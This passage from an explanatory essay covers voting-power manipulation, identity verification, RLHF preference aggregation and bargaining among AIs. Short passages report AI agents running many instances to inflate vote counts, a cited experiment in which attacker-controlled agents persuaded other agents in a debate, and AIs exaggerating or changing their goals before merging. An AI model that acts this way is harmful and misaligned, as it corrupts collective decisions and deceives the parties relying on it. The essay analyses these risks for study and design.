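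*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. One measure of power, the Shapley-Shubik index, applies the Shapley value to a game in which winning coalitions are worth 1 and all others 0. Suppose three players each have weight 2, and one of them splits into two players of weight 1 each.

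| Quota | Power before the split | Combined power after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, everyone must agree both before and after the split, so the player gains a second veto. With a quota of 5, all three players must agree before the split, but afterwards the other two need only one of the halves, so either half can replace the other.

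The result also depends on how we measure power. If one player has a weight of 2, four others have 1 each and the quota is 5, splitting into two players of weight 1 lowers the first player's total Shapley-Shubik index from 2/5 to 1/3. But it raises their total Banzhaf index, rescaled so that all players' indices add up to 1, from 5/17 to 1/3.

With n players, splitting in two can multiply a player's Shapley-Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. Splitting can also shrink the index to 2/(n + 1) of its original value. Splitting into more pieces can increase the index more. With a quota of 6, a player who could cut a weight of 2 into 100 pieces would have 100 of the 102 vetoes, and so 98% of the power.

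Working out whether a player would gain by splitting can be very hard. Aziz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for both indices, even if the player can only split into two equal parts. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that, for the Shapley-Shubik index and a version of the Banzhaf index, the problem is among the hardest in a class called PP, which researchers think is much larger than NP. A solution to a problem in NP can be checked quickly, but a player who has already chosen a split probably has no quick way to check in every case that they would gain from it.

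Computational hardness is only weak protection against splitting, because the proofs concern worst cases, which involve very large weights. Aziz and colleagues give a method that is fast when weights are small, and they use random sampling to estimate power in other cases. A good estimate may be enough for a manipulator.

### Drawing the borders

Someone who draws borders can give a minority control without inventing any voters. In the nine-voter example, four voters defeated five. Adding another tier triples the number of voters but only doubles the number needed to win.

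| Tiers, in groups of three | Voters | Smallest winning side | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 9% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 1.7% |

The minority also has to be in the right places. Four A voters can be placed among nine seats in 126 ways, and A wins in only 27 of them (21%). With 27 seats, eight A voters win in 2,187 of about 2.2 million placements, or about 1 in 1,000. Drawing borders at random therefore removes most of the advantage, although it doesn't guarantee that the majority wins.

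Other equitable rules allow even smaller winning groups. Bartholdi and colleagues describe a university where each person belongs to one department and one university-wide committee. If a whole department and a whole committee agree, their choice wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. With 10,000 people in 100 departments and 100 committees, 199 people can be enough to win. Whoever assigns people to committees has a lot of power.

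No equitable rule for n voters lets a group smaller than √n force the result. For example, suppose the voters sit in a circle and the result stays the same if everyone moves the same number of seats. If one group can force the result, so can the group formed by shifting it k seats. The two groups must share a member, since otherwise they could force opposite results. So for every k, the original group must contain two members who sit k seats apart, or the same member twice when k is 0. A group of s people has s² ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, so s² must be at least n.

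A stronger form of equality almost eliminates the problem. It requires that any two voters can take the places of any other two through some relabeling of the voters that never changes a result. For almost all electorate sizes, majority rule is the only rule that meets this requirement, treats both options alike, and lets one more supporter break a tie. Voting by district fails the requirement because a pair in the same district can't take the places of a pair in different districts without changing some results.

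### Counting people instead of names

Weighting groups by size removes the joint-bargaining paradox, but it lets a group gain weight by inventing members. Counting only verified people avoids both problems. A thousand AI agents working for one person then have a combined weight of 1, and one agent representing a thousand people has a weight of 1,000.

Small verification errors can still decide close votes. If 10,000 false identities pass the check in an electorate of a million, they can overturn any result closer than 50.5% to 49.5%. Real people can also sell or lend their identities. Verification therefore makes casting false votes as difficult as recruiting accomplices, but not impossible.

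Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and AI agents make such attacks easier. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that one registered agent can run as hundreds of instances, each with the same valid credential, and inflate the count in a vote. Running more instances takes only computing power, whereas finding human accomplices is slow. Limits on how fast an agent can act make the attack harder but don't prevent it.

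Some online systems check that each account belongs to a different human, using biometrics or social connections. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that these checks don't work for AI agents, because agents have no body to check and anyone can copy their abilities at almost no cost. No current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. The paper suggests basing uniqueness on a model's technical fingerprint, a statement from its operator or a deposit.

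*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a broader scheme that identifies an agent by its algorithm, its behaviour, its cryptographic identity and the liability that someone has delegated to it. It proves that the scheme resists Sybil attacks under certain assumptions about the cryptography and the systems. For voting, the link to a responsible person matters most, because a count of distinct models would give two votes to one person who runs two very different models and only one vote to a thousand people who use identical copies of the same model.

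Someone also has to issue the identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that no central body has the authority to require them on the open internet. Agents can also attack the systems that verify identities. And an attacker may not need false identities. The report cites an experiment by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate and used their confident arguments to persuade the others of a chosen conclusion. An identity check would not have stopped this, because the agents that were persuaded were genuine participants.

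### Fixing the total weight in advance

Another defence is to fix each side's total weight before anyone can split. If a side with a weight of 1 sends k negotiators, each has a weight of 1/k, as in Chae and Heidhues's solution. The side still gets 1/2, whether the negotiators share the payoff or divide it. A scoring rule can likewise count each of k identical ballots as 1/k of a vote. Proportional division of money already gives a side the same total whether or not it splits.

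Even with fixed weights, a quota can make splitting profitable when payment depends on power, as the weighted voting examples show. Fixed weights can also become outdated. If a town doubles in size, it gains no influence until someone updates the weights, and people who expect an update have a reason to inflate the population count beforehand. Someone must also decide which names belong to the same side, so this defence still needs some identity checks.

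### Should copies of an AI count separately?

If an AI agent only carries out a person's wishes, running a second copy creates no new interests and is no reason to give that person more weight. Whether a copy should add weight is a harder question if the AI has interests of its own. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have raised this question for digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and may matter morally.

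Counting every copy fully would give enormous power to whoever can make the most copies. Suppose one digital mind has a vote in an electorate of a million, and the mind and each of its copies duplicate themselves once a day. After 20 days there are 1,048,576 of them, enough to outvote everyone else. Human populations also grow, but too slowly for a group to win the next election by having more children.

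Dividing the original's vote among the copies removes this incentive. But if each copy can suffer separately, it seems unfair for a copy's say to shrink because someone else made another. Copies may also come to want different things as their experiences diverge. They would then be more like separate people than several negotiators for one client, and a single shared vote would be harder to justify.

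A society could count each copy's welfare fully while limiting how many votes the copies have. This would prevent anyone from winning elections by copying themselves. But if the society chose policies by adding up everyone's welfare, a million copies with the same needs could still outweigh everyone else, even if they had no votes.

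## What changes when AI systems aggregate or negotiate?

An AI system can be the procedure that combines people's values, and it can also be a party with values of its own. Developers often combine human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the developer trains the AI to give answers with high rewards. In the simplest case, this works like a Borda count.

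Most reward functions rest on the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x) is the reward for answer x, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

$$P(x\succ y)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}.$$

An annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either of two responses with equal rewards, and a 73% chance of choosing a response whose reward is higher by 1. Standard training fits a single reward function to everyone's choices, so it treats disagreement between annotators as noise.

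### Why training resembles a Borda count

Suppose annotators have compared every pair of answers. Training adjusts each answer's reward to make its predicted average win rate against all answers match the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the answers by their actual average win rates. This is also their Borda order, because an option's Borda score counts how often voters prefer it to each of the others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the exact equation, which has an extra term because standard training penalises extreme rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the match with the Borda count requires unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward function.

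The Borda count satisfies reinforcement, so an answer that wins in two groups of annotators should also win when we pool their data. But the answer can lose in the pooled data if the groups judged mostly different pairs. In the table, the first group supplies 90% of the comparisons between A and B, the second supplies 90% of those between A and C, and training gives every pair equal weight.

| | First group | Second group | Pooled |
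|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 40% | 90% | 45% |
| A beats C | 90% | 40% | 45% |
| B beats C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A's average against the others | 65% | 65% | 45% |
| B's average against the others | 55% | 30% | 52.5% |
| C's average against the others | 30% | 55% | 52.5% |

A ranks first in both groups but last in the pooled data, because each group mostly compared A with the one answer it preferred to A. If each group had supplied the same share of comparisons for every pair, A would have stayed first. Even then, pooling gives each comparison equal weight, so an annotator who judges 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who judges 100.

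Developers can choose a different voting rule by changing the training method. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that match different voting rules. A loss function measures how badly a reward function fits the data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Under ideal conditions, NLHF produces maximal lotteries, so it always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one.

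Simple reward functions can do worse than a Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues that when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's measured features, standard training can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that suitable weights on the comparisons can prevent this.

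### One reward function for each group

Some developers fit a separate reward function for each group and then merge the results. Averaging these functions can produce a different winner than fitting a single function to all the groups' comparisons.

| | Share who prefer A | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 99% | 4.60 |
| Second group | 20% | −1.39 |
| Third group | 20% | −1.39 |
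| Pooled comparisons | 46% | −0.15 |
| Average of the three rewards | – | 0.61 |

B wins if we pool the comparisons, and A wins if we average the rewards. The reward grows without limit as a group approaches unanimity, so the first group outweighs the other two. Averaging either win rates or rewards throughout is stable under regrouping, but this procedure averages win rates within groups and rewards across them. If the groups reported win rates instead of rewards, the average would match the pooled result.

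Whether averaging rewards is a mistake depends on what the rewards measure. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that RLHF should add up users' utilities. If each reward measured one person's strength of preference, averaging the rewards would do that. But the first group's large lead shows only that its members agree, and they may all care very little.

Pooled comparisons don't determine the average strength of preference. If two annotators each pick A over B 60% of the time, A's average lead in reward is 0.41. If one picks A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, the pooled rate is still 60%, but A's average lead is 2.76. Procaccia and colleagues prove that every training method that uses only pooled data can get the average reward wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some pair of annotators.

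Recording who made each choice helps. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator personal weights on them that sum to 1. The resulting personal models can serve as members of a jury. If the aim were instead to average everyone's reward function, each group would only need to report its average weights and its size, and the result would be the same however people were grouped.

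### Merging groups without sharing their data

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) combine group rewards without moving anyone's raw data to a central server. They treat each country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys as one group. An AI predicts how people would answer 2,554 survey questions, and a local model for each country scores how closely the predictions match the views of people there. The server can then combine the scores by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the AI has served badly.

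A later version, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 before merging them. Relative utilitarianism was unstable because it stretched each group's scores until the group's best option got 1 and its worst got 0. *APPA* doesn't stretch scores this way, so a group with little at stake can report nearly equal scores for every prediction.

The way people are divided into groups can still change the AI's best prediction. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the AI predicts the share of people who choose A. Each group's score falls in proportion to the gap between that prediction and the group's actual share. In one country 70% choose A, and in another 10% do. To make the lowest score as high as possible, the AI should predict 40%. But if the first country consists of two equally populated regions, where 90% and 50% choose A, and each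 region counts as a separate group, the best prediction is 50%. If the AI maximizes the average score instead, the best prediction is the median of the groups' shares, which also fails two-stage invariance.

Averaging also gives every country the same weight, whatever its population. The adaptive rule in *APPA* starts from equal weights, then gives more weight to groups with lower past scores. A group with a past score of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.9. In tests on two opinion datasets with three families of small models, this rule improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28% compared with plain averaging. But if one of two equally well-served groups registers as two groups with the same views, its share of the total weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

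Developers can also merge AIs after training them. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes methods that combine AIs trained for different objectives without training a new one. For weighted sums of rewards, this can match one-step training exactly. RLHF usually penalises an AI for moving away from its starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best AI for group g gives y with probability proportional to

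$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_g(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose each group trains an AI from the same starting model, with the same penalty and a common unit of reward. We can combine these AIs by raising each one's probabilities to the power of its group's weight, with weights that add up to 1, then multiplying the results and rescaling them to total 1. Multiplying the probabilities adds the weighted rewards in the exponents, so this gives the same AI as training on the weighted average reward.

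### Copied answers are not copied people

RLHF data often contain many similar answers because AI models write them. Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing answer barely changes the existing answers' rewards and gives the copy almost the same reward as the original. Both differences must shrink toward zero as the copy gets closer to the original. Standard training does not meet this definition, even under their assumptions that there are enough comparisons to show the true win rates and that similar answers have similar value to each annotator.

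In their experiment, they asked gpt-4o-mini for descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, and had it play three types of annotator. Type 1 made up 40% of the annotators and ranked romance first, then art, then food. Type 2 (30%) ranked food first, then romance, then art, and type 3 (30%) ranked art first, then food, then romance. Each dataset contained 1,000 comparisons. The second dataset also included descriptions that focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food.

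The topic with the highest reward changed from romance in the first dataset to art in the second. The annotators' tastes explain the change. If they always picked their preferred topic and chose at random between two descriptions of the same kind, the average win rates would be as follows.

| | Original topics | Restaurants added | Food and restaurants share one topic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
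| Romance | 53.3% | 50% | 53.3% |
| Art | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Food | 46.7% | 47.5% | 46.7% |

Art beats food by 70% to 30%, and food beats romance by 60% to 40%. Adding a second version of food therefore helps art and hurts romance.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers, and its weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. For example, if the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last answer is added, the two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Their total is 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone. The weighted method is provably robust to approximate clones, and in the Paris experiment it gave each topic roughly the same reward with and without the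 restaurant descriptions. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but the topics and tastes were artificial, so it can't show how common the problem is.

This method protects against copied answers, but it doesn't reduce the weight of annotators who resemble each other, so someone with ten accounts still has ten times the influence. AI developers can also exploit copied options. Berker and colleagues point out that a company could enter a slightly modified version of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes. If the ranking method is vulnerable to clones, the new entry might change the order of the other models.

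### When AIs act for different parties

An AI delegate that bargains for a group leaves the one-step Nash outcome unchanged only if it meets the conditions for neutral delegation, such as judging agreements by the geometric mean of the group members' gains. AIs that act separately also need to agree on how to trade one party's interests against another's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* studies agents that can't communicate or affect each other but reason alike, so each agent's choice is evidence about what the others will do. It proves that if their contributions to each party's utility add up, the outcome is efficient when they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. If they can make smooth trade-offs and use different weights, the outcome is inefficient.

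Suppose one AI counts Ann's utility twice as much as Ben's, and another counts Ben's twice as much as Ann's. At the margin, the first AI trades 2 units of Ben's utility for 1 of Ann's, and the second trades 2 of Ann's for 1 of Ben's. If both undo their last trade, Ann and Ben each lose 1 unit and gain 2.

One way to choose common weights is to rescale everyone's utility to have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein argues against this because the resulting compromise can leave a party worse off than no compromise would. Suppose the first party chooses between a₁ and b₁, and the second chooses between a₂ and b₂.

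| Choices | First party's utility | Second party's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ and b₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b₁ and a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b₁ and b₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If the parties look after only themselves, they choose a₁ and a₂. Both sets of utilities have the same variance, so the compromise is to maximise their sum, which means choosing b₁ and a₂. The first party loses 1 and has no reason to take part. This objection applies to any fixed set of weights, including those that make adding up utilities stable under regrouping. The Nash solution, by contrast, never leaves anyone below their disagreement payoff.

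Another problem with the Nash solution in this setting is that some agents may do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein shows that, when contributions are additive, there is always some compromise that no subgroup would leave if it expected the others to respond in the harshest efficient way. If the others do what is best for themselves instead, such a compromise may not exist. For instance, two agents that cooperate might leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

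### One AI with several moral views

A single AI might be unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider treating the theories as parties in a bargain. If an agent gives theory i a probability of pᵢ, it chooses the action a that maximises

$$\prod_i\big(u_i(a)-d_i\big)^{p_i},$$

where uᵢ measures how good the action is according to that theory. The disagreement point d is hard to interpret, since there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. It could be the worst outcome for each theory among the efficient options, the result of choosing a theory at random, or simply doing nothing.

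Counting a theory as one or as several identical versions doesn't change the outcome. If we split a theory with a probability of 0.6 into two identical versions with 0.3 each, their exponents still add up to 0.6, but an agent that follows its most probable theory could switch to a rival with a probability of 0.4 after the split. Splitting a theory can't add weight the way sending extra negotiators did, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

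But the result can depend on whether the agent makes its decisions together or one at a time. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give money either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives two moral theories equal probability. Under the first, the money matters much more, and under the second, not killing matters much more.

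| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The first number in each pair is the value according to the first theory. If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the average value is 0 according to both theories. If she bargains over both together, she reduces extinction risk and lets two die, which has a value of 9 according to each theory. The joint bargain settles each decision in favor of the theory with more at stake in it. With the disagreement point at −10 for both, each theory gains 19 instead of 10.

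This is a problem of regrouping decisions rather than people. Adding up the values avoids the problem here if the units stay the same. Reducing extinction risk wins the first decision by 19 to 1, and letting two die wins the second by 19 to 1, so separate decisions give the same result as a joint one. Rescaling the values within each decision would bring the problem back, because both decisions would then be tied. AI negotiators could have the same problem if a company assigned a different pair to each issue. To avoid this, they would need to negotiate over all the issues together, or at least agree beforehand how much each issue matters.

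The bargaining approach's advice can depend on which decisions are considered together, and no agent can consider every decision of its life at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a serious weakness. They also object to how the approach handles risk. Suppose James is torn between giving money to poor people and to animals, and each theory's value is proportional to what its cause receives. Bargaining rates an equal split no better than a coin toss for the whole amount, although many people who want to split the money would reject the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a probability-weighted sum of values. However, bargaining doesn't need a common unit for different moral theories, and it gives somewhat less power to unlikely theories on which the stakes are enormous.

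### Should merging AIs add or multiply?

A similar dispute concerns AIs that might merge into a single successor. Suppose one AI serves Ann, another serves Ben, and their successor will have 12 units of a resource to divide between the two people. Each person's utility is proportional to their share. If the successor maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives everything to whoever has the greater weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all divisions. If it instead maximises the product of their utilities, it gives them 6 each.

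Defenders of the sum reply that the two AIs can bargain before they merge. Any efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum, so they can choose a fair agreement and give the successor the matching weights. This works well if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. For example, if Ann's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of what they get, equal weights produce an equal split. In the original case, the weights aren't enough, so the AIs must also write the division into the successor's instructions. They could instead toss a coin for all 12 units, but the loser would then want to break the deal.

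The division that maximizes the product can also change over time. Suppose a coin toss will decide how the resource can be used. If it lands heads, only Ben can use the 12 units, so he gets them all. If it lands tails, the successor can divide them as it likes. Before the toss, the product of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities is highest if Ann gets all 12 units after tails, because each of them then expects 6. But a successor that recalculates after tails will divide the units equally, so before the toss Ann can expect only 3 units and Ben 9.

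People who favour the product see nothing irrational in keeping to the original plan. Ann accepted the possibility of heads because she would be compensated after tails, and Ben's good prospects were part of the deal. Critics answer that a successor that keeps to the plan must go on considering outcomes that can no longer happen, and must resist Ben's demand to start again. A fixed weighted sum avoids this problem because it ranks the remaining options the same way before and after the toss.

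Merging under a weighted sum requires AIs to trust each other more than staying separate does. An AI can exaggerate how much it cares, or change its own goals beforehand to make its demands more convincing. Inspecting its code may not help, because a neural network doesn't contain a utility function that anyone can read directly. If the AIs stay separate and each keeps a veto, they don't have to give up all their power based on such claims, but they may act inconsistently when they can't consult each other. The case for a weighted sum is therefore strongest when the AIs can check each other's goals and foresee most of the choices their successor will face. If they can't, fixing the weights at the start risks bad results in situations that neither of them has considered.
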